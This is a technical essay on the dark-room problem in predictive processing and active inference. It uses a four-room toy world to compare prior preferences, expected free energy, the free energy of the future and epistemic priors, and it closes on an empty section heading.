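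An agent with prior preferences can still get stuck in a dark room if those preferences favour predictable observations. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that prefers whatever transitions its model can predict with certainty. Such an agent stays where it expects the least surprise, which is the dark room. To prevent this, the paper proposes changing a scaling parameter in the preferences.

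### Hunger that the agent can foresee

Hunger would presumably drive a person out of a dark room eventually, but the philosopher Colin Klein denied that prediction alone could explain this. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) discusses predictive processing, the family of theories on which the brain's central job is to minimize prediction error. Klein observed that if he lay still with his eyes shut, he could predict his growing hunger perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote this passage and conclude that the challenge is to explain why minimizing prediction error should make anyone leave, even to eat. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes the same fate as a life in which predictions of darkness, silence and lack of food all come true.

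For example, suppose the agent in the four-room world has a hunger gauge that reads "fed" at each meal and for three steps afterwards, and "hungry" from then on. In the dark room the agent can forecast every reading, so the gauge adds no surprisal under a model that only forecasts. The agent therefore has no prediction error to correct, even when the gauge reads "hungry".

Defenders of the theory answer that a brain does more than forecast the state of the body. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, explains this answer using interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. The brain predicts normal levels of blood sugar and water, and when a level falls below the prediction, the animal acts to restore it. In *Controlled Optimism*, a reply to Sun and Firestone, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say that an animal can keep expecting adequate blood sugar throughout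 a famine.

This answer works in the four-room world, even for the cave dweller. If the agent has separate preferences for the gauge, 15/16 for "fed" and 1/16 for "hungry", a hungry step adds 4 bits of surprise and a fed step adds only 0.09. For a hungry cave dweller, another step in the dark then carries 5 bits in total, while a trip to the kitchen carries 3.09. It will eat at every fourth step and spend the other three in the dark.

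The agent now has two different probabilities for hunger. It forecasts that it will certainly be hungry if it stays in the dark room, while its preferences give hunger a probability of 1/16. It needs the forecast to tell that staying leads to hunger, and the preferences to have a reason to avoid it.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that writers on predictive processing have failed to separate two theories that differ on whether preferences are distinct from predictions. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, the only mental states are predictions. Predictions of good outcomes drive action, and they persist despite contrary evidence. In preference predictive processing, which dates from 2015, the agent keeps its beliefs about the world in one set of tables and its preferred outcomes in another. Junker and colleagues imagine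 an agent that prefers red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red. They conclude that preferred outcomes are effectively desires, which fits the view of David Hume that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

Klein's argument therefore works against an agent that only forecasts, but not against one with separate preferences. However, a preference such as the extra 4 bits for being hungry is hard to tell apart from a drive, and Klein thought the theory was supposed to do without drives. In *Predictive Processing*, his response to Sun and Firestone, Klein (2020) lists what is missing from the usual toolkit: "no desires, no drives, no reward signals".

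### The charge of triviality

The psychologists Sun and Firestone grant that Friston's reply solves the dark-room problem in one sense. If people predict that they don't linger in dark rooms, lingering creates prediction error and leaving removes it. But they object that the same move could explain anything. One could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Their objection set off an exchange of letters in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

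Sun and Firestone compare the debate about self-prediction to a 1950s dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner wanted to explain all human behaviour by reinforcement, in which rewarded actions become more frequent. Chomsky listed things that people do without any obvious reward, such as talking to themselves when alone or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner's answer was that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false, because such activities often aren't rewarding, or true only in a sense so loose that it would fit any behaviour and explain none. Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction has the same problem, because either people don't really have predictions about how long they stay in rooms, or "prediction" just means whatever they end up doing.

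In the four-room world, every room, even the static one, is the favourite under some set of preferences. If the agent gives each static pattern a probability of 0.24 and each of the other four observations 0.01, surprise in the static room falls to 2.06 bits, while surprise in every other room is 6.64 bits. As with Thornton's camera robots, an observer can always find preferences that match what the agent does.

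Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the theory is highly testable once one specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. Everything else must then follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. They add that the traditional explanation, that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably, is no less circular.

Fixing the preferences in advance produces predictions. An agent with the first set of preferences should avoid the static room when somebody locks the kitchen, and should be indifferent between the dark room and the clue room. But an agent that collects 2, 0 and −2 points would do the same, so these predictions test the preferences, and confirming them gives no reason to think that the agent minimizes surprise instead of maximizing reward. Sun and Firestone (2020) complain in their second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive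 Brain*, that their critics call the theory testable without saying what evidence should raise or lower anyone's confidence in it.

Friston had already conceded part of the charge in 2012, when he agreed that a principle of minimum surprise is a truism, since agents that frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. He argued that the free energy principle goes further because it explains how living things manage this. For example, they must infer the causes of what they sense. Klein thought this was undoubtedly true but that hardly anyone had ever denied it. He thought the principle might be an idealization that is literally false but still useful, like the frictionless plane in physics.

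Sims is more sympathetic and points out that natural selection is similarly circular, yet almost nobody denies that it is an empirical theory. The comparison helps only up to a point, because biologists can count an animal's offspring without first deciding what the animal's design is for. Measuring an animal's surprise requires a model, and under this reply the animal's way of life determines that model.

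Sims also separates the dark-room problem into several worries that critics often conflate. The negative problem is why a surprise-minimizer doesn't avoid all stimulation. The positive problem is whether such an agent would ever play, explore or take an unexpected opportunity. The triviality problem is whether the theory still has any empirical content. Prior preferences deal with the negative problem, as the example of the agent in the kitchen shows.

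The positive problem is harder because an animal's usual condition may not be good for it. In 2012, Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked whether a person who had been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be a rare state for her. Sims answers that a deeper expectation of staying fed and acquiring resources outweighs her expectation of being poor. This is plausible, but each such case requires another expectation, and the growing list creates the triviality problem.

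### When to revise a prediction and when to act on it

A thirsty person who predicts drinking water but isn't drinking any has a prediction error. Sun and Firestone point out that the person can remove the error either by finding water or by no longer predicting a drink. The second is usually easier, so the theory needs to explain why people look for water instead.

People revise the prediction when they learn that the water is unsafe, fast for religious reasons or go on hunger strike, so making it unrevisable would not fit how they behave. One could instead add exceptions, as in "I drink when I'm thirsty unless the water is unsafe, or I'm fasting, or ...". Sun and Firestone doubt that anyone is born with a clause about religious fasts, and they think that a prediction with enough exceptions merely describes, after the fact, what a person does.

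Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that whether an agent acts or revises a prediction depends on precision, a measure of how much confidence the brain places in a prediction or a sensation. The agent keeps a very precise prediction despite contrary evidence and acts to remove the error, but it revises an imprecise one. Some predictions about the body are precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or are learned from other people. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than those about food. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics but keeps getting poor marks will lose confidence in that expectation, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief about her abilities. On their view, the agent's model also contains expectations about when to act and when to revise.

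Counts can replace precision in the four-room world. Suppose the agent treats its preferences as a record of 32 imaginary observations (16 meals, 4 blanks, 4 of each symbol and 1 of each static pattern) and adds every real observation to the record. Someone locks the kitchen, and the agent waits in the dark room. After 12 blanks, the record contains as many blanks as meals. After the thirteenth, a blank carries 1.40 bits of surprise and a meal 1.49. The agent will now stay in the dark room even if the kitchen opens again, because it has revised its prediction instead of acting on it. With 3,200 imaginary observations in the same proportions, this would take 1,201 blanks. Bruineberg and colleagues similarly use counts to set how quickly a simulated agent changes its beliefs about the environment.

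A high count keeps the agent from getting used to the dark, but it also makes the agent slow to stop wanting meals if the food goes bad. The agent should stop after a single bad meal, without waiting for 1,200 observations. Junker and colleagues take a similar argument from Klein's later work. It holds that the predictions that drive action must resist revision to explain action, but must also be open to revision to explain how people learn what is worth having.

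One could let precision vary with the situation. Junker and colleagues reply that something must then decide when to change it. If the agent adjusts its own precision as it sees fit, the explanation has put a second agent inside the first. Van de Cruys and colleagues would say that the agent learns these settings by Bayesian inference, as it learns everything else. This outlines an explanation, but their two-page letter doesn't develop it.

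Attempts to learn the preferences themselves in this way have had odd results. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations from 2021 in which an agent first explores and then comes to prefer the outcomes it has observed most often. When it ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal, it learned to seek obstacles. They compare it to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random from the menu, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that spaghetti must be the favourite. The locked-out agent in the dark room makes the same mistake when it comes to prefer blanks because it has observed them most often.

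### Optimism and pessimism

Van de Cruys and colleagues called their answer controlled optimism because an agent has to predict good outcomes before it has evidence for them. The prediction leads to action, and the action often makes it true. They cite the placebo effect, in which a confident expectation of relief changes responses to pain as far down as the spinal cord. The optimism has to be controlled because an agent that expects too much will be disappointed and lose confidence in its later predictions. (Anil Seth and colleagues sent the journal a separate reply, based on curiosity.)

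In their second letter, Sun and Firestone improve the dark room by adding a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. They call the result the Homeostatic Room. Every expectation about the body now comes true. They think people would still leave, so expectations about the body can't be the whole explanation. An agent that also expects to see friends and go on hikes will leave this room too. In the four-room world, the Homeostatic Room would be a dark room where the gauge always reads "fed". The cave dweller would stay there for good, and the first agent would still prefer the kitchen because it expects to taste a meal.

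But the added expectations count as optimistic only because the agent wants what it expects. An optimistic ascetic looks forward to a day of solitary meditation, not to a feast with friends. Sun and Firestone conclude that calling the expectations optimistic brings desires back into a theory that was meant to replace them. They say that appealing to evolution doesn't avoid this problem, because the ascetic's wishes don't follow from what helped our ancestors survive.

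Sun and Firestone also raise the problem of pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much on an evening out might take less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If people act to make their predictions come true, this person should drink more, and the friends, who now predict it too, should help bring it about. Similarly, an investor who expects the stock market to crash doesn't try to crash it. Sun and Firestone consider the answer that people don't know their real predictions, but find that it requires an implausible degree of self-ignorance.

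The pessimism objection affects agents whose forecasts also serve as their preferences, as the four-room world shows. Suppose that the kitchen door is unreliable and the agent forecasts, with probability 0.9, that it will end up in the static room. If the same distribution also represents its preferences, each static pattern has a probability of 0.225 and a surprisal of 2.15 bits. A meal has a probability of at most 0.1, so its surprisal is at least 3.32 bits. The agent will therefore choose the static room because it expected to end up there. If its preferences are separate, the forecast doesn't make the static room more attractive, and the agent will try the kitchen door. The objection is therefore a strong argument against optimistic predictive processing, but preference predictive processing avoids it by including something like desires.

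In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), Fisher and Hohwy work within Friston's framework but object to the word "optimism" in this debate. An agent that seeks out a dark room also expects to find itself in its usual states there, so by the same reasoning it would be an optimist, even though looking for somewhere dull isn't optimistic. People can also expect the worst and look for evidence of it. Fisher and Hohwy prefer to keep the word for a bias that psychologists can measure, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones.

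They then offer their own explanation of why an agent leaves. Everything decays, so an agent should lose confidence in its current beliefs over time. The dark room will seem increasingly uncertain, and the agent will leave in the hope that somewhere else is safer for a while. This gets the agent out of the dark room without any preference for food or light. But the same doubt would also drive it out of the kitchen, and gives it no more reason to go from the dark room to the kitchen than the reverse. In the four-room world, the agent also knows that the dark room never changes, so its doubt would be mistaken.

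### What the reply takes for granted

People keep raising the dark-room objection in its original form. In his 2024 book *Living on Earth*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and rarely leave, and that "there's more to life than that". Lundh replied in March 2026 that this objection does not apply to the free energy principle, because surprise depends on a model and human models include a preference for light. Lundh is right that low entropy alone doesn't satisfy the principle, but Godfrey-Smith's "more" could include a preference for light. In a review, Lundh also expresses doubts about describing preferences as beliefs that the preferred states are likely. It is hard to credit a bacterium with such beliefs, and Lundh thinks a description of how things are cannot replace a prescription of how they should be.

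In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated agent to explore the paradox. They blame it mainly on an assumption left over from traditional cognitive science, that an agent should have an accurate model of its world. This explanation fits the agent's preferences well. An agent in the dark room whose only model was accurate would predict a blank, see a blank and stay. The 3 bits that make the first agent leave measure how badly its preferences describe the room. The explanation fits the rest of the model less well, because the agent also has to know which room serves the meals.

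The reply shows that an agent can minimize surprise and still leave a dark room, which the original objection denied. It also explains how bats, cave animals and people could all follow one rule and live so differently, but not why any of them has the preferences it has. Clark made this point in the dialogue, saying that one has to assume a way of life and a span of time before asking which model has the least surprise, and that he couldn't see how the principle determined either.

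An evolutionary explanation needs more detail than the reply provides. Klein noted that an animal can survive without being well adapted. For example, a change in its environment can leave it alive but sterile. Natural selection depends on reproduction, which the free energy principle barely addresses. Sims asks how an inherited preference could work inside the brain. If the preference is only a representation in the brain, prediction errors should revise it like any other belief. If it is a fixed feature of the body, such as metabolism, its effect on the brain's predictions still needs explaining. Sims thinks the free energy principle can explain this by treating the body and the genes as part of the same inference. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the evolutionary answer as a hypothesis not yet known to be correct.

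An engineer has to choose numbers for the agent's prior expectations before the answer is known. The same paper mentions a machine with high internal rewards for cleaning dirty clothes, and calls an artificial agent's state of highest reward its "dark room". Keeping the agent out of an unlit room is then only a small part of the task, because an agent can get stuck on any observation it prefers strongly enough.

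The preferences used here also give the clue room and the dark room the same expected surprise, 3 bits. If the kitchen closed, the agent would have no reason to choose the clue room, the only room where it could learn something. Raising the preference for each clue symbol to 1/4, and lowering the preference for the meal to compensate, would reduce the clue room's expected surprise to 2 bits, and the agent would go there. But the expected surprise would still be 2 bits after the agent had learned the hidden bit, so it would keep watching the symbols with nothing left to learn.

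## Adding a value for information: expected free energy

An agent needs a reason to visit the clue room, and that reason should fade as it learns the hidden bit. Active inference provides this reason by scoring plans with expected free energy, written G, where lower is better. G is the surprise that the agent expects under its prior preferences minus the information that it expects to gain.

### Two forms of the score

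The simplest plan is a choice of which room to enter next. For each choice, the agent's model predicts how probable every combination of observation o and hidden state s would be. Call this prediction q(o, s). Let q(s) be the agent's beliefs about the hidden state before the observation, q(s | o) its beliefs afterwards, and c(o) the probability that its preferences give to o. In this notation, the definition that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, examine is

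G = Σ q(o, s) log₂ [q(s) / (c(o) q(s | o))]

The lower half of the fraction is a wishful version of the agent's model. It keeps the agent's way of inferring s from o but replaces the predicted probability of o with the preferred one. Splitting the logarithm gives the first standard form:

G = −Σ q(o) log₂ c(o) − Σ q(o) D(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))

The first term, the preference cost, is the average surprisal of the predicted observations under the agent's preferences. The second is the expected information gain, called epistemic value in active inference. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up G over the steps.

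The second form follows from two equations already in use. The preference cost equals H(o) + D(q(o) ‖ c(o)), and the expected information gain equals H(o) − H(o | s). Subtracting one from the other removes H(o):

G = D(q(o) ‖ c(o)) + H(o | s)

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The remaining noise, H(o | s), is called ambiguity in active inference.

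The ambiguity term must be added to the divergence, not subtracted. With a minus sign, the static room would score as well as the kitchen, so the sign matters to anyone who builds such an agent from a description in words. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) at one point describes G as the divergence "minus the ambiguity", which must be a slip, since the paper's own derivation requires a plus.

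### The four rooms scored by expected free energy

With the preferences that favour food (1/2 for a meal, 1/8 for a blank or for each clue symbol, 1/32 for each static pattern), the scores in bits for a first visit are these:

| Room | Preference cost | Expected information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clue room | 3 | 0.531 | 2 | 0.469 | 2.469 |
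| Dark room | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Static room | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The agent still chooses the kitchen and never visits the clue room. That is reasonable, because the hidden bit has nothing to do with food. If someone locks the kitchen, the agent now prefers the clue room to the dark room. The two rooms score the same on preferences, so the clue room's advantage is exactly the expected information gain, which shrinks with every visit.

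If the preferences are flat, with probability 1/8 for each of the eight possible observations, every observation has a surprisal of 3 bits under those preferences. The clue room scores 2.469 and the other three rooms score 3, so the agent goes to the clue room purely to learn. Once it knows the bit, it has no reason to prefer the kitchen, just like an agent that scores rooms by information gain alone.

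Between these extremes, the strength of the preferences determines the relative value of information. Suppose that a meal has a preferred probability of 0.16 and each of the other seven observations has 0.12. The kitchen scores 2.644 and the clue room 2.528, so the agent chooses the lower score and looks at the clue first. A second look would score 2.848, so the agent then goes to eat. A designer who doubles every reward in such a system also halves the relative value of curiosity, perhaps without noticing.

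Many active inference agents choose plans at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−G) when G is in bits, instead of always taking the best one. With the preferences that favour food, such an agent would choose the kitchen about 60% of the time, the clue room 22%, the dark room 15% and the static room 4%. It wouldn't get stuck in any room, but it would still look at the static now and then.

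The static room has no epistemic value because q(s | o) is the same as q(s) for every pattern, so the divergence between them is zero. In the second form, with flat preferences, the static room has a risk of 1 bit and the dark room has a risk of 3 bits, because four varied patterns match flat preferences better than an endless blank does. The static room's 2 bits of ambiguity exactly offset this difference, so the two rooms score the same.

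All this assumes that the agent already knows that the static is random and how likely each pattern is. If it doesn't, it can learn those probabilities too. *Planning and navigation as active inference* therefore divides epistemic value into salience, the expected information about hidden states, and novelty, the expected information about the fixed quantities in the agent's model. An agent that didn't know how often each pattern appears would find some novelty in the static room at first, and less with every visit.

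### A maze with an informative cue

The usual test of expected free energy is a T-shaped maze that Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015. One of the two arms contains a reward, but the agent doesn't know which. A cue in a third location shows where the reward is. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* explains that an agent that enters either arm has to stay there, so it can't try both. According to *Generalised free energy and active inference*, the empty arm is aversive, while the starting point and the cue are neutral. The agent therefore gains only information by visiting the cue.

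In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) ran a version with five places: a start, a junction, two arms and the cue. The agent can move only between neighbouring places, so the detour to the cue takes time. At first it believes each arm is equally likely to hold the reward. It plans four steps ahead, makes one move, updates its beliefs and plans again. Its preferences concern only where it ends up, and they make the rewarded arm about 7.4 times as probable as any other place.

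They compared five planning methods over 200 episodes each. Two use preferences without any value for information, and the other three include an epistemic term.

| Method | Episodes with a visit to the cue | Episodes that reached the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0% | 48% |
| Preferences, corrected for over-optimistic planning | 0% | 52% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 100% |
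| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 100% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% |

The first two agents guessed and were right about half the time. All the others went to the cue and then to the correct arm every time. A simulation in *Making the Environment an Informative Place* shows that an agent eventually stops visiting the cue if it runs through the maze many times while the reward stays in the same place. By then the cue has lost its epistemic value, just as the clue room does.

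The result is clear, but the maze suits the method. In the version by Nuijten and colleagues, the score has terms for risk, ambiguity and novelty, and the risk concerns places instead of observations. At the cue, the reward's location determines the observation, while everywhere else two observations are equally likely. A step at the cue therefore avoids 1 bit of ambiguity and gains 1 bit of novelty, so both terms favour it.

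In the four-room world the two terms conflict. If the hidden bit is a fixed quantity to be learned and the agent likes all four rooms equally, the clue room scores 0.469 − 0.531 = −0.062 bits relative to the dark room, where both terms are zero, so the agent looks once. A second look would score 0.469 − 0.211 = +0.258, so it goes back to the dark room only 90% sure of the bit. If the symbols matched the bit less than about 89% of the time, it wouldn't look at all. A preference for unambiguous places draws the agent to the dark room, so a designer who states preferences over places has to check that novelty is large enough to outweigh it. Flat preferences over observations avoid this problem because they reward the variety that comes with the noise.

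An agent could also reach the reward without valuing information for its own sake. Suppose it can consider the plan "go to the cue, then to whichever arm the cue indicates". This plan always succeeds, while going straight to an arm succeeds half the time, so the preference for the reward is enough to send the agent to the cue. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information. The two agents that guessed couldn't consider this plan because their planned actions depended on where they would be, not on what the cue told them.

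A second maze also shows that an epistemic term can make up for a planner's lack of foresight, but not reliably. The right goal gave a reward of 1, the wrong goal −1 and a safe exit 0.33. An agent that looked at the cue came back to a random place, so it couldn't choose its next moves in advance. With standard expected free energy, which scores fixed sequences of moves, the agent went to the cue in only 66% of episodes and reached the right goal in 61%. It reached the right goal in 94% with sophisticated inference, which works out how the agent's beliefs will change along the way, and in 100% with the method that uses epistemic priors.

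In a third environment, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. Agents with the correction for over-optimism reached the goal in 89% of episodes whether or not they had the epistemic term, but those with the term took about 31 steps on average instead of 27. The agents could see the key and the door as they moved about, so they did not need to make a separate trip to gather information.

### Curiosity as long-run surprise minimization

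In *Curious Inferences* (2020), part of the exchange of letters about the dark room, Anil Seth, Millidge and colleagues explain why an agent that minimizes surprise would seek information. An agent's actions change what it will sense later, so to keep prediction error low over a long time, it must know enough about the world to bring about the sensations it expects. Gathering that knowledge may raise prediction error for a while. An agent that minimizes surprise in the long run must therefore be "a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present". Seth and colleagues identify the quantity to be minimized over the long run with expected free energy, and its information term leads the agent to leave the dark room.

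The argument works when the agent can use what it learns. If the hidden bit showed which of two doors led to the kitchen, visiting the clue room would greatly reduce the agent's later surprise. In the four-room world, the bit only helps predict more symbols. With the kitchen locked, an agent that knows the bit still expects 3 bits of surprise per step under its preferences. Learning the bit therefore doesn't reduce its long-run surprise, but an agent that minimizes expected free energy goes to the clue room anyway.

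Sun and Firestone accept that leaving the dark room can reduce total surprise over time, but they ask how much time. Seth and colleagues mention only "long temporal horizons", which could mean a day, a lifetime or the whole history of the species. The choice of horizon can determine whether the agent leaves. Suppose that the only way from the dark room to the kitchen takes ten steps through the static room, and that each step brings 3 bits of surprise in the dark room, 5 in the static room and 1 in the kitchen. Over n steps, staying brings 3n bits and leaving brings 50 + (n − 10), so leaving brings less surprise only if n is greater than 20. An agent that looks 15 steps ahead will stay, and one that looks 30 steps ahead will leave. Either behaviour therefore fits the theory unless the horizon is fixed beforehand.

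Seth and colleagues could reply that researchers can estimate the horizon from some of an animal's choices and test it on other choices. They do say that different versions of expected free energy make different predictions about behaviour, and they point to models of eye movements. But their letter gives no horizon for leaving a dark room.

People also do things that seem to have no predictive use over any time horizon. Sun and Firestone's first letter mentioned poetry and rollercoasters. Their second adds people who replay a favourite song or reread a poem they love, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime. The song and the poem are too familiar to teach much, and the patient won't live long enough to benefit from better predictions.

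These cases trouble the theory in different ways. A poem that the reader knows by heart has an expected information gain close to zero, so any reason to reread it must come from the preference term. One can always add a preference for the poem, at the price of the triviality charge. (A reader may of course find something new in it, but the objection only needs the cases where they don't.)

The formula for G can account for the patient's trip because it credits information when the agent gains it, whether or not the information has a use. With one step left and the kitchen locked, an agent in the four-room world would still choose the clue room, where G is 2.469 bits, over the dark room, where it is 3. But the letter justified this credit by its long-run benefits, and here there are none. Its argument therefore doesn't support an agent that seeks information for its own sake, which is what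 the formula describes, but only one that seeks information when it will be useful later.

Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry "in the details", but they don't regard this as a failure because they see the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses. Sun and Firestone find these priorities odd. They agree that eye movements matter, but say the puzzle was about people, for whom art, adventure and moral purpose are not rare distractions. They cite Andy Clark, who co-wrote the 2012 dialogue, in support. In *A nice surprise?*, his 2018 paper on predictive processing and the pursuit of novelty, Clark called the human drive for self-actualization "the most genuinely challenging incarnation of the Darkened Room worry". Expected information gain can explain why someone opens an unfamiliar book, but it explains much less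 about why they want to become a poet.

### Free energy extended into the future

Seth and colleagues also wrote that epistemic terms arise naturally from the mathematics and don't have to be added separately. Three of them, Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz, had already examined that claim in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and reached a less favorable conclusion.

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the claim that an agent that minimizes free energy must believe it will keep doing so, or else it would choose plans that don't minimize it. Since the agent hasn't made its future observations yet, it has to minimize the free energy it expects. *Planning and navigation as active inference* gives a short version, in which expected surprise is uncertainty, so an agent that minimizes surprise must choose plans that resolve uncertainty.

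This last step uses "uncertainty" in two senses. The first is expected surprise, the entropy of the next observation. It is 1 bit in the clue room and 0 in the dark room, so an agent that minimizes it chooses the dark room. The second is uncertainty about hidden states, which the agent can reduce only by going to the clue room.

Millidge and colleagues asked what ordinary variational free energy becomes if one simply applies it to a future observation and averages over what that observation might be. They required the result to keep two properties of the original. It should measure the divergence between the agent's beliefs after the observation and its generative model, and it should never be less than the expected surprisal. They called the quantity that meets both conditions the free energy of the future. Written with p̃(o, s) for the model, including any preferences, it is

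FEF = Σ q(o, s) log₂ [q(s | o) / p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy has the same form except that q(s), the belief before the observation, replaces q(s | o) at the top of the fraction. This one change accounts for the agent's curiosity. Millidge and colleagues split the free energy of the future into two costs:

FEF = −Σ q(o, s) log₂ p̃(o | s) + expected information gain

The information gain now has a plus sign, so an agent that minimizes the total should learn as little as it can. Variational free energy, which applies to present observations, likewise includes a term that grows as the agent's beliefs move away from its prior.

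The effect is clearest for an agent without preferences. Its p̃ is just its actual model of the world, and the first term is the remaining noise. The clue room scores 0.469 + 0.531 = 1 bit, the static room scores 2 bits, and the dark room and the kitchen both score 0. These are the predicted entropies of the four rooms, so the most direct extension of free energy into the future reproduces plain surprise minimization and its dark-room problem.

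With preferences over observations, the penalty on learning is less severe than Millidge and colleagues suggest. If the agent's inference is exact and its model has the same wishful form as in the definition of G, the first cost for the clue room is 2.469 bits. Adding the information gain of 0.531 bits gives 3 bits, which is the preference cost alone, so the agent is indifferent to information instead of averse to it. It still has no curiosity, and the central claim still holds that expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. For the clue room, that is 3 − 0.531 = 2.469 bits. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is there "by construction".

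The subtraction also means that lowering G need not lower expected surprisal. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, but when inference is exact, G is a lower bound on expected surprisal, so reducing it doesn't force expected surprisal down. With flat preferences, an agent that moves from the dark room to the clue room lowers G from 3 to 2.469, while its expected surprisal stays at 3.

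The sign of the information term isn't obvious. Ortega and Braun (2015) commented on the 2015 maze paper in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?* They accept that such terms can act as bonuses for exploration under certain conditions, but also interpret them as the cost of processing information.

Millidge and colleagues didn't want to give up curiosity, so they looked for a better starting point. They proposed that an agent should make the future it predicts as similar as possible to the future it wants, as measured by the divergence between the two:

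FEEF = D(q(o, s) ‖ p̃(o, s))

They named this the free energy of the expected future. It contains the same information term as G, with the same minus sign. Unlike G, it equals ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so the agent can use one objective for both perceiving and planning.

The difference from G is that the new score subtracts the noise H(o | s). Millidge and colleagues describe this as a further push to explore, towards places where the agent's model is less certain what it will observe. In the four rooms, with exact inference, the ambiguity drops out and only the risk remains:

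| Room | G, food preferred | FEEF, food preferred | G, flat preferences | FEEF, flat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Clue room | 2.469 | 2 | 2.469 | 2 |
| Dark room | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Static room | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An agent that prefers food behaves sensibly under both scores. With flat preferences, though, an agent using the new score goes straight to the static room and has no reason to leave, because the score favors varied futures and noise is the most varied. The proposal has a cleaner derivation than expected free energy, but it leads an agent without strong preferences into the noisy-TV trap.

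### Epistemic priors

Expected free energy may be ordinary free energy applied to a different model, even if it isn't ordinary free energy applied to the future. Bert de Vries and colleagues took this approach in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), and the 2026 paper of the same name, which contains the maze experiments, refines their result. Both papers keep the formula for variational free energy but multiply the agent's generative model by its preferences and by extra factors called epistemic priors.

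Variational free energy contains the logarithm of a fraction with the model in the denominator, so multiplying the model by a weight w changes the free energy by −log₂ w. In a simplified case, each room's weight is 2 to the power of its expected information gain. The clue room gets 2^0.531, or about 1.44, and the others get 1. This weighting lowers the clue room's free energy by 0.531 bits, from 3 to 2.469, and turns ordinary free energy into expected free energy.

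The full construction has three such priors, and each one produces a term of G:

- The prior on actions favours plans that leave many future states open. Together with the preferences, it produces the risk.
- The prior on states favours those with predictable observations, which produces the ambiguity.
- The prior on observations favours those that would change the agent's beliefs about unknown parameters. It produces the novelty.

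With these in place, variational free energy equals the expected value of G plus a complexity term that penalizes departures from the original model. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the idea to agents that must also learn how their observations arise and how their actions change the world. It summarizes the approach as "we keep the objective and change the model".

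A prior is normally what an agent believes before it starts to reason, but an epistemic prior depends on the conclusions the agent will reach, because information gain compares beliefs before and after an observation. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) describes this as a self-consistent optimization problem, in which the agent has to find beliefs that are optimal for a model those same beliefs help to define. Standard numerical methods reliably found solutions in Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries's experiments.

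It is debatable whether this derives curiosity from free energy minimization or assumes it. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce G, not to express intuitive preferences. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding the priors to the model is exactly equivalent to leaving the model unchanged and adding certain entropies to the objective. The paper attributes everything specific to active inference to the choice of those entropies, and shows that proper planning needs a further correction for the agent's uncertainty about its own actions.

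Supporters of expected free energy put the assumption in a similar place, the prior over paths. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) says that planning emerges from placing "priors over paths to minimise expected free energy", and it traces the form of G to a version of the free energy principle that describes whole paths through time. Millidge and colleagues had left open the possibility of a deeper origin of this kind in the continuous-time version of the theory. But a prior that favours plans with low G already contains the curiosity it is supposed to explain.

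The epistemic term can still be justified by its results. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues tested it in RockSample, a standard planning problem in which an agent on a small grid can check rocks from a distance, collect them for a reward or a penalty depending on their quality, or leave for a fixed reward of 1 point. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent with the full set of terms retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks and averaged 4.01 points. The agents without the novelty term went straight to the exit every time and got 1 point. One of these agents had the other epistemic priors, so a preference for unambiguous states did not substitute for the novelty term's reward for learning. All the agents held their beliefs about the rocks fixed during planning, so they couldn't foresee that a check would change those beliefs. As in the maze, the bonus for information compensated for this limitation.

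The freedom to add priors also lets a designer build an agent that gets stuck. Suppose the prior weights each room by 2 to the power of its predicted entropy. With flat preferences, the static room then scores 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the clue room 2 bits, and the dark room and the kitchen 3 bits each. The agent chooses the lowest score, so it keeps watching static, even though it performs variational inference just as faithfully as the curious agent.

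## Testing an agent that seeks surprise

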